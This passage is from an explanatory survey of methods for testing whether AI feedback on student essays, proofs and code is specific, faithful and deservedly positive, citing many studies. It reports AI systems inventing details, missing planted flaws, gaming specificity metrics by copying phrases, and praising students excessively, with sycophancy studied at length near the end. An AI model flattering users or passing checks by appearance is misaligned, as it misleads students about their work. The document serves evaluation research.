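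The other weakness is that one model both wrote and judged the feedback. Schaus and Ronval point out that the judge can't favour its own style, because every paragraph has the same author. But if the model misreads a minus sign both when writing the feedback and when judging it, the mistake makes the feedback easier to match to the work. A different model or a person would be a safer judge. Schaus and Ronval treat specificity only as a necessary condition for useful feedback, and leave it to students and teachers to judge usefulness.

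### Why invented detail passes

The three messages about the 9:00 start show what the test can and can't detect. Suppose a second student has the same assignment and argues that school should keep starting at 8:00, because sports practice would otherwise end after dark. A judge sees both arguments and has to decide which one each message was written about.

Message A fails the test because it could go to either student. Both state a position, give reasons and could add more evidence. Message C matches the first student, the only one who mentions the parents' objection and the next town's grades. Message B also matches the first student, because it refers to a case for a 9:00 start and to parents who worry about work. The survey of 200 students it mentions appears in neither argument, so it doesn't make either match worse than the other, and B passes along with C.

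Invented details fail this test only if they happen to describe another student's work. If the second student had also argued for 9:00, mentioned the parents and cited a real survey, the judge would probably assign B to the wrong student. That can happen when a system mixes up two files, but most invented details don't describe any student's work.

The version that uses human reviews gives a different result for B. B's only criticism is that the student should explain the survey, and no teacher who had read the argument would write that. Its overlap is therefore zero even before shuffling, and the relative drop is undefined. Researchers should report the matched overlap along with the relative drop, since a very low overlap can indicate invented points.

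Simple counts of detail are even easier to satisfy. *ActReview* (2026) calculates a review's specificity from its references to places in the paper (such as "Figure 2"), technical terms, and quantitative details. Like the formula of Chu and colleagues, this measure doesn't check whether the details are true, and "200 students" would even raise B's score. These counts also depend heavily on the model's instructions. *PRAIB* (2026) found that a longer prompt raised the number of references to figures, tables, sections and equations by a factor of 1.2 to 5.5, depending on the model.

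One can also measure genericness directly by counting stock phrases. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* did this for ICLR reviews, using phrases such as "hyperparameter sensitivity" and "computational cost" that suit almost any machine learning paper. Each phrase appeared in Llama's reviews of 9 to 37 of 50 papers, and in GPT's reviews of 0 to 8. In 192 human reviews, no phrase appeared more than 14 times. Counting phrases takes little effort, but a model can avoid the listed phrases and still give the same advice in other words.

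### Changing the work and checking whether the feedback changes

Another test alters one feature of the work and keeps the feedback system the same. The feedback should change too if it depends on that feature. This altered-work test requires access to the feedback system, whereas the shuffling test can also be run on existing messages.

To apply the altered-work test to Message B, the researcher adds a real survey of 200 students to the argument and asks the same system for feedback again. If the system discusses a survey both before and after the change, its comment doesn't depend on whether the work contains one. For Message C, the researcher could add that grades stayed flat in similar towns that kept the 8:00 start. The warning that grades may have risen for another reason should then weaken or disappear.

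In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) applied this idea to 133 published AI papers. They used a language model to make 391 versions with faulty reasoning. In one, the claim that a system beat text-only baselines and earlier speech models became a claim that it beat "all existing models". In another, a consistency score of 0.907 in a table became 0.807, which undercut the conclusion drawn from it. They also made 540 versions with harmless changes, such as British spelling, passive sentences or a different layout.

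Twelve review systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, then reviewed the originals and the altered papers. Damage to the reasoning should have produced more comments about soundness, fewer positive statements and lower scores. But no system's reviews changed significantly more after the damaging edits than after the harmless ones on any of these measures. To check that their test could detect a good reviewer, Dycke and Gurevych built an artificial one that always mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the paper's score, and it passed on all three measures.

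Even when the changes left a paper's content alone, the two reviews shared only 27% to 57% of their statements, depending on the system. Without these harmless versions, someone comparing reviews of the original and damaged papers would have seen large differences and might have credited the systems with noticing the flaws. However, because the measures are averages, they would show no change if a system replaced one complaint about soundness with a complaint about the planted flaw.

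Those models are now old, and studies of newer systems report much better results. These studies usually check whether a review mentions the planted error. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) tested the system that wrote an AI review for each of the 22,977 papers in the full review phase of AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The researchers planted 783 errors in papers from the previous year. With a single prompt, the model caught 42.9% of them. The full system, which reviews a paper in several stages and then criticises its own draft, caught 63.9%.

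The full system caught 76% of the faults in technical correctness but only 45% of those in how a paper presented its significance. The stage devoted to significance had caught 53% of the latter, so some correct findings were lost before the final review, a loss that evaluating only the final feedback would have missed.

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that its best system, which used GPT-5.5, caught 71.6% of planted errors. In Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system caught 71 of 100 errors in ten psychology papers and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. A system can find a contradiction by comparing two passages, but noticing a deletion requires knowledge of what the paper should contain.

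Detection rates like these can overstate how well a system detects flaws if it criticizes everything. Litvak did not measure false positives, and all 5,481 reviews that Biswas and colleagues judged were of altered papers. Suppose 40% of a system's reviews of intact papers report missing comparisons, and 64% do after someone removes a comparison. Only 24 percentage points of the 64% come from the alteration. Researchers could subtract the other 40 points if they also had the system review the original papers.

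Inserted contradictions test grounding better than inserted mistakes in famous formulas, which a model can find from memory without following the paper's argument. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed numbers in the abstract or introduction so that they conflicted with the results, reversed conclusions but left other statements unchanged, and rewrote descriptions of figures to contradict the figures. In some manuscripts, a reviewer could find the error only by looking at the figure.

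Student drafts provide a natural version of the test because the work changes between drafts. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) compared the mix of comments at different draft stages. The teacher's feedback changed significantly in five types of comment, the best model's in three, and some models' in none. This is weaker evidence than a controlled edit would provide, since a system could comment accurately on each draft and still keep the same mix of types.

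Researchers can also keep the work the same and change something that should not affect what is true of it. *Marked Pedagogies* (2026) did this with 600 middle school essays by varying the description of the student in the prompt. A language model can give different feedback on identical input, so both kinds of test need repeated runs to show how much of the difference is due to chance.

### Rating specificity directly

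Most schools can't run these experiments, but they can have raters read the feedback next to the work. Lo, Wong and colleagues, in *Stretching AI's reach*, did this at a university in Hong Kong. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from early 2024, commented on 37 drafts of a 1,500-word history report. It wrote one comment for each of nine rubric items, or 333 in all. The prompt told it to support its comments with specific examples from the draft. Two raters then compared every comment with the draft and recorded whether it was accurate and whether it cited an example:

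| | With an example | Without an example |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 127 (38.1%) | 160 (48.1%) |
| Inaccurate | 9 (2.7%) | 37 (11.1%) |

59% of the comments had no concrete example, even though examples were requested in the prompt. When accurate comments contained examples, 69% of those examples illustrated only strengths and 22% only weaknesses, where students most needed examples.

Comments without examples were also wrong more often, 19% of the time against 7% for those with examples. This difference may come mostly from one item, referencing, so it doesn't show that citing the draft makes a model more accurate. The model rarely gave examples on that item, which accounted for 29 of the 46 inaccurate comments.

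Many comments reused the wording of the rubric. One student was told, in nearly the same words the rubric uses for top-level work, that each body paragraph contained relevant evidence, but two of the paragraphs contained none. Rubric language can sound precise because it names particular features of good writing, but the same sentence could go to every student in the class. Swapping the comments between two drafts would quickly reveal this.

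Raters and students also need a definition of "specific". In an interview, one of the Hong Kong students called the AI feedback "very specific" but later described some of it as vague. Lo and colleagues worked out that by "specific" she meant that it followed the rubric. *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing* avoids this confusion with a five-point scale, on which 1 means the feedback "could fit almost any essay", and an instruction not to score by length alone.

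AI judges can apply similar definitions to large numbers of messages. Learning Commons' *Student Response Specificity*, a tool released in June 2026 for developers of educational software, uses GPT-5.4 to score each message 1 or 0. The score depends on whether the feedback refers to something specific in the student's answer, avoids stock phrases, and shows an accurate understanding of what the student wrote. The third criterion makes the test stricter than a count of references, so Message B should score 0.

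Learning Commons offers separate evaluators that check whether feedback names a real strength, gives a usable next step, correctly identifies whether the student needs to revise, and isn't too much for the student to manage. It has validated them only for grades 8 and 9 and for short answers in which students complete a sentence with "because", and it advises against using them for grading or placement.

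In the documentation's example, a student writes that AI-powered pets could help around the house. The feedback repeats this idea, agrees with it, and asks for other details from the article to strengthen the claim. It scores 1 on all three features, but a template that copies a phrase from each answer and adds the same request every time could get the same score. Learning Commons suggests requiring the model to quote or restate part of the answer before giving guidance. This would tend to raise the score even if the guidance became no more specific.

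The shuffling test has the same loophole, because a judge can use the copied phrase to match the feedback to its answer. A researcher can close it by deleting the restatement and shuffling only the advice. Advice such as "Can you find some other details from the article" would then fit almost any answer to the assignment.

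## Checking each statement in the feedback against the work

Message B passes the shuffling test despite its invented survey of 200 students, because the rest of the message fits the argument for a 9:00 start. A slower method is to split the feedback into separate statements and look for each one in the work, which lets a rater see that the survey isn't there.

### The procedure

The check has four steps:

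1. Split the feedback into single statements. One sentence can contain several.
2. Sort them into observations, judgements and suggestions. An observation describes what is in the work, a judgement evaluates it, and a suggestion proposes a change.
3. Find the passage in the work on which each observation depends.
4. Label the observation supported if the work confirms it, contradicted if the work shows it to be false, and unsupported if the work does neither.

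Researchers who study text generation call contradicted statements intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported ones extrinsic hallucinations. For Message B, the four steps give this result:

| Statement in Message B | Kind | Passage in the argument | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student argues for a 9:00 start | Observation | First sentence | Supported |
| The case is well organised | Judgement | | |
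| The student cites a survey of 200 students | Observation | None | Contradicted |
| The student makes a point about sleep | Observation | Second sentence | Supported |
| The survey strengthens that point | Judgement | | Depends on the survey |
| The student mentions parents who worry about work | Observation | Fourth sentence | Supported |
| The student is fair to those parents | Judgement | | |
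| The student should explain who ran the survey | Suggestion | | Depends on the survey |

Judgements and suggestions get no label of their own, but many of them depend on an unstated observation. For example, advice to explain who ran the survey assumes that there is a survey. The rater should write that observation out and check it like any other.

The statement about the survey counts as contradicted because the rater can read all five sentences of the argument, and none cites a survey. If the rater had only the first page of a longer essay, the same statement would count as unsupported. Some remarks, such as "You obviously wrote this in a hurry," remain unsupported however much the rater reads.

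A passage can also support a statement without spelling it out. *FaithLens* (2025), a paper on detecting unfaithful text, includes a prompt for a language model to assign the same three labels. Under its instructions, a statement counts as supported if the document strongly implies it, and the model must show its evidence. This rule is needed for Message C, which assumes that the student credits the later start with the better grades. The student implies this but never writes it.

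The rater also needs the version of the work that the feedback was written about. In *CRJudgeBench*, a test set of comments on code, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) describe an AI judge that was checking the comment "Unused import" (an import is a line that loads code from elsewhere). The judge was about to reject the comment because it had searched the file as it stood before the programmer's change, which added the import. Students revise their drafts too, so a rater who opens the latest version may mark accurate feedback as false.

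In long works, the third step is hard even for experts. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) linked the criticisms in 60 reviews of AI papers to the claims they disputed. They found an explicit target for 120 of 168 criticisms. Some of the other 48 may have answered claims that the paper only implied or that the reviewer had read into it. In a pilot, the annotators' choices of target scored only 28.5 for overlap, where 100 means identical choices, and 45.8 when similar wording earned partial credit. An author may make the same claim in several places, so it is safer to measure whether raters agree that a supporting passage exists than whether they pick the same one.

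### Supported share and coverage

The labels lead to a simple score:

supported share = supported statements / (supported + contradicted + unsupported statements)

Only observations count, including those implicit in judgements and suggestions, because only observations can be checked against the work. Each observation counts once, even if it is repeated.

A second score measures how much of the work the feedback deals with:

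coverage = important features that the feedback correctly addresses / all important features of the work

Raters should list the important features before they read any feedback, or the feedback will influence the list. For the argument about the 9:00 start, a teacher might list one notable strength, that it raises an opposing view, and four weaknesses: the jump from the later start to better grades, the thin reply to the parents, the sweeping "everyone", and evidence about sleep that comes only from the writer's friends.

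| Message | Supported share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 2 (1.00) | 0 of 5 (0.00) |
| B | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 1 of 5 (0.20) |
| C | 5 of 5 (1.00) | 3 of 5 (0.60) |

Message C contains five observations, all of them true: parents object, the student's only reply is that health matters more, grades rose in the next town, the student credits the later start for the rise, and the word "everyone" appears in the last sentence.

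Message A gets the same perfect share for two observations, that the student takes a position and gives reasons for it. Both would be true of almost any argument, so a strict rater might exclude them as too general to check. The share would then be zero divided by zero, which gives no score. Either way, only coverage shows how much less A offers than C, so studies should report both the share and coverage, along with the number of checkable statements.

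B's share of 0.75 seems high for a message whose only suggestion is impossible to follow. The formula counts the false statement about the survey as just one of four statements, although a judgement and the suggestion also depend on it. Raters can correct for this by recording how serious each error is.

*HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for AI comments on code changes. Each claim in a comment gets a 1 if something in the change fully supports it and a 0 otherwise, and a single 0 makes the whole comment a hallucination. In the paper's example, a programmer changes a program so that it no longer waits while it looks up a user. The AI comment warns of SQL injection, an attack through database queries. The warning is sensible in general, but this change doesn't touch any query.

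This rule correctly fails Message B, but it also fails longer messages more often. If every claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, a message with two claims passes about 90% of the time and a message with ten passes about 60%. Taken literally, the rule would also fail Message C, because nothing in the argument can prove that grades may have risen for another reason. Separating suggestions from observations avoids this.

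### Hallucinations in feedback on project reports

*On Assessing the Faithfulness of LLM-generated Feedback on Student Assignments* (Jia, Cui and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known count of such errors in educational feedback. It compared two systems on 50 project reports from a graduate software course. The systems were BART, an older language model trained further on 434 reports and the instructor's feedback on them, and GPT-4, which was given five examples in its prompt. Two annotators marked the hallucinated sentences and labeled each as contradicted or unsupported.

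| System | Contradicted | Unsupported | Total hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BART | 16.0% | 11.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 9.8% | 13.7% | 23.5% |

In one sentence that the student's work contradicted, the system advised adding a table of contents to a report that already had one. Both models are now far out of date, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but the coding still matters because its two main weaknesses would distort a study of any newer system.

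The first concerns GPT-4's tendency to begin by summarising the report. Jia and colleagues point out that these summaries were accurate but no help to students, and that they may have lowered the measured rate of hallucination. If 13% of GPT-4's sentences were accurate summary, its hallucination rate in the remaining sentences would be about 27%, level with BART's. In the one sample of GPT-4's feedback that the paper prints, one sentence in four is summary.

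Gohr, Lawn and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Feedback Generation for Undergraduate Mathematics*, describe a related loophole in their own evaluation. They judge feedback by whether a language model can work out the student's grade from it, so a "feedback generator" could copy out the student's answer and leave the language model to grade it. The copy would also get a perfect supported share. A study can prevent this by counting restatements of the work separately and calculating the share from the remaining observations.

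The second weakness is in how suggestions are coded. When the feedback advised the student to consider adding examples or mock-ups of the proposed changes, the annotators labelled the sentence unsupported and explained that it was irrelevant. But the sentence makes no claim about the report, except perhaps that it has no mock-ups, which a rater can check. If the report already has them, the advice rests on a false observation, and if it doesn't, the advice may or may not be useful but isn't a hallucination. This coding would penalise Message C for suggesting that the student explain how families could manage the later hour.

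Summaries make a system look more faithful than it is, and suggestions make it look less faithful. These errors may not cancel out, because systems differ in how often they summarise and make suggestions.

Another of Jia and colleagues' examples shows that the label can depend on what the system received. One comment asked for the code in a larger font. The font in the student's report was small, but the system had received only plain text, with no information about fonts, so the annotators called the comment unsupported. A developer can learn from that label that the system was guessing, but the comment is still true of the student's report. A study of feedback quality should check comments against the work as the student submitted it.

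The annotators' kappa of 0.693 comes from 1,430 sentences that BART generated under various settings, not from the comparison of the two systems. It measures agreement only on whether a sentence was hallucinated, so it doesn't show that people can reliably tell contradicted statements from unsupported ones, which is the distinction the table depends on.

### Errors that the student's answer does not reveal

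A newer study found far fewer errors when the system received more information. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined feedback that GPT-4 gave to 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich. For each of the 38 exercises, GPT-4 received the question, the instructor's solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer. Of 2,389 feedback messages, 167 (7.0%) contained at least one error.

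GPT-4 made these errors more often where students most needed help. It made them in 137 messages about incorrect answers (about 11%) and 30 messages about correct ones (about 2.6%).

| Error | Messages |
|---|---|
| Quartiles taken from an earlier table instead of the current one | 34 |
| A yes-or-no variable for children in the household treated as a number of children | 30 |
| One formula for chi-square shown and a different one explained | 14 |
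| A correct answer of 0.3021 euros rejected because the solution gave 30 cents | 10 |
| Ordered categories confused with unordered ones | 8 |
| Incomplete explanation of which correlation coefficient suits which data | 6 |
| Invented content, such as birds and fish in a question about cats and dogs | Fewer than 5 |

A rater who compared the feedback only with the student's answer would miss most of these errors. Finding the quartile error requires checking the question's data, and recognising the errors about types of variable requires knowledge of statistics. In exams, the rater therefore needs the question, the data and the solution as well as the answer, and should record which of these each false statement contradicts. Feedback that agrees with the solution can still be wrong, as it was for the students who answered in euros.

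The first two errors in the table account for 64 of the 167 faulty messages, and GPT-4 made no errors on 13 exercises. An exam without the two exercises where those errors occurred would have produced a much lower rate. An overall percentage depends heavily on the tasks, so it poorly predicts how the same system will do on another exam.

The 7% could also be too low. One author screened all the messages, and a second checked only the flagged ones, so the second author could remove mistaken flags but not find errors the first had missed. On the other hand, Herklotz and colleagues defined errors broadly, flagging anything that might mislead a student in a first statistics course.

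### Inventing faults and missing them

The supported share treats all observations alike, but most of the consequences of feedback come from the faults it reports. Two standard measures apply to these:

precision = real faults reported / all faults reported

recall = real faults reported / all real faults in the work

The teacher listed four weaknesses in the argument. Message C reports three of them and nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.75. Message B reports only an unexplained survey, a fault the argument doesn't have, so it scores 0 on both. Message A names no particular fault, so its recall is 0 and its precision is undefined.

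Mentioning more faults that the system suspects but isn't sure about raises recall but usually lowers precision. For example, a message with ten criticisms of the argument might include all four weaknesses and six faults that don't exist. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.4.

Some early feedback systems found most of the real errors but also reported many that did not exist. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* summarises a 2024 study by Estévez-Ayres and colleagues that tested two models on finding synchronization errors. These errors occur when parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. Recall was often close to 1, but precision never exceeded 0.44 because the models kept reporting errors in programs that had none.

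The trade-off remains in professional code review. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a tool of that name with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. OpenCodeReview had a precision of 25–38% and a recall of 12–20%, depending on the model it used. With two of its models, Claude Code found more of the known issues (23–29%), but its precision was only 7–8%. A programmer would have to read about 13 of Claude Code's comments to find one that matched a known issue, compared with three or four of OpenCodeReview's. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *CR-Bench* that agents designed to find every hidden issue can bury the real ones among spurious findings.

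These precision figures may be too low, because a comment counts as correct only if it matches an issue on a prepared list. A real fault missing from the list counts as invented. This is another reason to label unmatched criticisms by hand before calling them false.

*OpenCodeReview* attributes its tool's higher precision to a separate step that reviews the draft comments. This step deletes a comment only if the changed code directly contradicts it, and keeps comments that the changed code neither confirms nor refutes, because they may be about code elsewhere in the program. A system with access to only part of the work should therefore treat unsupported statements differently from contradicted ones.

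#### Checking reported faults by running the program

Running code can test the precision of feedback on a program without relying on a rater's opinion. In *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*, Heickal and Lan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small older model, for an input that would make a student's faulty program fail, and for the correct output. They then ran both the student's program and a correct one on that input. In 66% of cases only the student's program failed, so the feedback had exposed a real fault. In 24% both programs failed, which usually means the "correct" output was wrong, and a student who trusted it would look for a fault that didn't exist. In the other 10%, the feedback exposed no fault.

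The same model also wrote hints in plain language, and Heickal and Lan had GPT-4.1 judge 442 of them. It labelled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. A model can describe a fault correctly and still miscalculate an output, so the error rates for hints and test cases need not match. Still, the gap between 34% unusable test cases and 2% incorrect hints is a reason to check some of the hints by hand before accepting the lower figure.

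#### Faultless work as a control

Essays and proofs can't be tested by running them, but researchers can ask for feedback on work that has no faults. Any fault the system reports is then a false positive. Gohr and colleagues did this with exemplary solutions from a first-year mathematics course, but most of the system's objections were correct. It found a calculation error and two solutions that proved the wrong statement.

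Most of the mistaken objections arose because the system didn't know the rules of the course, such as which earlier results students could use without proof. Gohr and colleagues conclude that stating these rules in the prompt would prevent many of these objections. A rater who didn't know the rules either would probably accept the objections, since they would be reasonable under other rules.

#### Missed faults in a programming course

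Missing information also explains many of the complaints in Mihaylova, Logacheva and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance*. Students in an online web development course received feedback from GPT-4o and could vote each message "Good" or "Poor". The researchers compared the 31 "Poor" messages with the students' programs and the course materials, and gave some messages more than one cause:

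- In 12 cases, the advice referred to an older version of the technology.
- In 12, the feedback reported a fault, but the course materials did the same thing as the student, so there was no actual error.
- In seven, the feedback found nothing wrong although the program had failed its tests.
- In four, it named the wrong fault and missed the real one.
- In three, it was correct, and the student later used it.

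The first two groups lower precision, the third lowers recall, and the fourth lowers both. These counts can't provide an error rate, because students voted on very few messages, and nearly all the votes came from a part of the course that covered technology newer than GPT-4o's training data. The last group shows that a complaint doesn't prove there was an error.

Students are likely to notice some of these errors more than others. The programming students could see that their tests had failed, so they could tell that a message reporting no faults was wrong, but essay writers have no such warning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that feedback which calls a wrong answer correct is especially harmful because students find it harder to detect. A study that collects only complaints will therefore tend to undercount the faults that feedback missed.

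#### Automatic detection of unfaithful statements

Precision and recall also apply to programs that search feedback for hallucinations. Researchers often combine them into an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Jia and colleagues' best detector, a version of GPT-3.5 trained on labelled sentences, reached a macro F1 of 72.1 out of 100. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, which were 86.9 for faithful sentences and 57.2 for hallucinated ones. The score for hallucinated sentences matters more, but it is only about 12 points higher than a program would get by flagging every sentence. About 29% of the sentences contained hallucinations, so such a program would have a precision of 29%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of about 45.

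More recent results vary widely. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues report an F1 of 85 on code review comments at the software company Atlassian. Pan and colleagues set a harder test, in which 435 of the 1,199 comments are unsound. Reviewers wrote 65 of the unsound comments, and the researchers created the other 370 by altering sound ones. They reversed a claim (changing "these imports are not used" to "these imports are used"), changed a function name, or attached the comment to a different place in the same code change.

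GLM-5.3, the strongest general model tested, accepted 98.7% of the sound comments but caught only 20.8% of the unsound ones. It judged 70.5% of all comments correctly, but these figures imply that accepting every comment would have been correct for about 64%. A model trained for the task caught 37.7% of the unsound comments. Most of the unsound comments are artificial, so the results may not carry over to AI systems' own errors. Still, each altered comment keeps nearly all the words of a sound one, which makes the set a good test of whether a judge checks the code or only the wording.

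### What a matching quotation proves

Requiring feedback to quote the work makes it easier to check, because a simple program can then search the work for the quotation without a rater or an AI judge. Wang (2026) tried this in *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education*, using 544 messages about failed student programs from Heickal and Lan's course. The prompt prohibited unsupported claims and invited the model to include an exact excerpt from the student's code.

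The program found an exact match in 16 of the 544 messages (2.9%). The system tried once to repair the other 528, then deleted 484 references it still couldn't verify. The model was very small, with 1.5 billion parameters, so this failure rate is weak evidence about leading systems. Exact matching can also fail because of a harmless copying error.

The deletions are a more general problem. After them, 95.4% of the messages had all the required parts: an observation, a next step and a way for students to check their own work. But deleting a false quotation removes only the part that a program could check and doesn't correct the diagnosis that came with it. Deleting the words "of 200 students you cite" from Message B would leave the advice about the survey just as useless and make the error a little harder to see.

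Wang's program also tests only whether the quoted code exists, so a quotation can be exact and the judgement still wrong. Gohr and colleagues give a clear example from a test of their system, for which they wrote a proof that infinitely many multiples of 6 are sums of two primes. The proof uses the fact that every prime above 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. Since there are infinitely many primes, at least one of these two groups must be infinite. Adding 5 to each prime in the first group, or 7 to each in the second, gives the required multiples of 6.

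GPT-4.1 quoted the step about the two groups almost word for word and called it "not justified". But the step is sound, because if an infinite set is split into two groups, at least one of them must be infinite. The model then advised using the infinitely many primes that leave a remainder of 3, although the only such prime is 3 itself. A source check would confirm the quotation and the claim that the proof contains this step, but a student who followed the feedback would still abandon a correct proof for one that cannot work.

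To catch such errors, a rater has to ask separately whether the passage behind each judgement exists and whether the judgement follows from it. Raters agree much less on the second question. When the experts in Ou and colleagues' pilot rated how well founded each criticism was, their agreement was below 0.2 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and uses the same scale. Raters should therefore record a reason for each answer, such as "an infinite set split in two leaves one infinite part", so that another rater can check it without sharing the first one's overall impression.

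## Measuring whether praise is deserved

Checking statements against the work can show that a praised feature exists, but not how much praise it deserves. Message A makes two true observations, but it also calls the whole argument wonderful. To show that "wonderful" is too strong, a rater has to know how strong the praise is and how much praise the argument deserves.

In *Sycophantic Praise*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) estimate both quantities and subtract one from the other. They call the measure SyPr, after sycophancy, a language model's tendency to flatter people or agree with them too readily.

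### Praise, agreement and emotional validation

Vennemeyer and colleagues define praise as a positive evaluation of someone's attributes, performance or products. That excludes several other friendly remarks that a student might receive:

| Remark | Example |
|---|---|
| Praise | "That's a strong argument." |
| Agreement | "Yes, schools should start at 9:00." |
| Emotional validation | "I can see why early mornings frustrate you." |
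| Encouragement | "Keep going, the next draft will be easier." |

Praising an argument is different from agreeing with its conclusion, and a teacher can do either without the other. The two are harder to separate in mathematics, where saying "That's correct" both expresses agreement with the answer and evaluates it. SyPr counts this phrase as praise of the lowest intensity.

Raters can't separate these remarks by tone. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) studies AI tutors under pressure from students who say things like "please don't tell me I'm wrong". It points out that a warm, hedged correction looks deceptively like giving in warmly. A rater has to check whether the tutor corrected the mistake.

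Praise and agreement also seem to be separate inside language models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) gave models simple problems along with a user's answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5. They compared the models' internal activity when the reply did and didn't praise the user, and when it did and didn't agree, treating true and false answers separately. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for praise, the models flattered users more but agreed with them about as often as before. Strengthening the pattern for false agreement had little effect on praise. Training a model not to endorse mistakes may therefore leave its flattery unchanged, so an evaluation has to measure the two separately. The experiment did not distinguish deserved from undeserved praise, because it treated all praise of the user as sycophantic.

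Praise also differs in its target. Person praise is for the student ("You're a gifted writer"), process praise is for how they worked ("You thought carefully about the parents' side"), and outcome praise is for what they produced ("This is a clear opening"). In the psychological research that Vennemeyer and colleagues review, person praise is associated with self-worth that depends on success, and process praise with persistence. The four models they tested mostly gave outcome praise.

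### Why counting positive words is not enough

Nearly all AI feedback contains positive words. *Evaluation of Large Language Models' educational feedback in Higher Education* (2026) found general praise in all 35 pieces of feedback it analysed, so a checklist item for praise would have given every piece the same mark.

Counting words also misclassifies some phrases. "Perfectly adequate" is faint praise even though it contains a strong positive word, and "terribly effective" is a compliment despite "terribly". A language model or a careful rater can avoid such mistakes, but even a perfect measure of how positive a message sounds would not account for the quality of the work. "This is an excellent argument" sounds equally positive whether the argument is excellent or, like the one about the 9:00 start, does not deserve that much praise.

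Specific praise is easier to check than vague praise. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* describes a writing tool designed to avoid flattery by combining specific praise with criticism. But specific praise can still be undeserved, as Message B's praise for the invented survey is.

### How SyPr works

SyPr needs the feedback, an estimate of the work's quality and an estimate of how well its author would normally do. The calculation has four steps:

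1. A language model labels each sentence of the feedback as person praise, process praise, outcome praise or no praise, and gives any praise an intensity between 0 and 1. Adding up the intensities for each type gives the observed praise, *P*.
2. The researcher scores the quality of the work, *V*, and the author's expected score, *E*, both from 0 to 1. The difference, *V* − *E*, shows how far the work exceeds expectations.
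3. A formula turns this difference into warranted praise, *W*.
4. Any observed praise above the warranted amount is excess praise, *X*.

The formulas for the last two steps are:

*W* = *a* × logistic(*b* + *c* × (*V* − *E*))

*X* = max(0, *P* − *W*)

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Warranted praise therefore rises as the work exceeds expectations, but never goes above *a*. The final score is a weighted sum of three excesses, one for each type of praise.

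Suppose a five-year-old and an engineer both solve the same simple arithmetic problem, and both receive the reply "Great answer! What a brilliant solution!" The two sentences are outcome praise with intensities of 0.5 and 0.7, so *P* is 1.2. With the invented parameters *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = 4, the results are:

| | Child | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the answer (*V*) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
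| Expected score (*E*) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Difference | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Warranted praise (*W*) | 1.86 | 0.71 |
| Observed praise (*P*) | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Excess praise (*X*) | 0 | 0.49 |

The same reply is warranted for the child but excessive for the engineer. The reply to the child could have contained more praise without penalty. It would also have scored zero with no praise, because SyPr doesn't penalise feedback for praising too little.

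Vennemeyer and colleagues estimated the parameters from human judgements and got *a* = 3.22, *b* = −1.34 and *c* = 4.23 for all three types of praise. With these values, work that exactly meets expectations warrants 0.67 of each type.

Calculating the excess separately for each type of praise can miss flattery that is spread across types. In the invented example, if the engineer receives three sentences of outcome praise, each with an intensity of 0.7, the excess is 1.39. If one sentence instead praises the engineer's mind, one the method and one the answer, each type stays just below its limit of 0.71 and the excess is zero, although the reply is no less flattering.

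Long feedback, by contrast, can score high without exaggerating, because observed praise grows with every sentence that contains praise while warranted praise stays the same. With the real parameters, feedback that mildly praises five genuine strengths of an essay, at an intensity of 0.2 each, exceeds the limit for an essay that meets expectations. Researchers who apply SyPr to long feedback should check whether high scores come from exaggerated praise or just from many modest remarks.

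### Agreement with human judgements

Two of SyPr's authors labelled the praise in 1,000 responses from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as warranted or excessive. The kappa for their agreement was 0.742. They used some of the labels to estimate SyPr's parameters and the rest to test the measure.

The main test statistic is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen response with excessive praise gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. A value of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC is the same calculation as the Mann-Whitney effect in the NeurIPS padding trial.

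Vennemeyer and colleagues also showed complete exchanges to two American schoolteachers who had not worked on SyPr. The teachers received a definition of praise and brief instructions, but no training in the measure.

| Measure | AUROC, authors' labels | AUROC, teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 as a judge | 0.700 | 0.699 |
| Earlier measure of social sycophancy | 0.763 | 0.708 |
| Observed praise alone | 0.851 | 0.758 |
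| SyPr | 0.919 | 0.843 |

The earlier measure covers emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing, so its weaker result supports measuring praise separately from these. GPT-5.4 received the full context and a five-point rubric for excessive praise, but its ranking of the responses was still worse than one based on observed praise alone.

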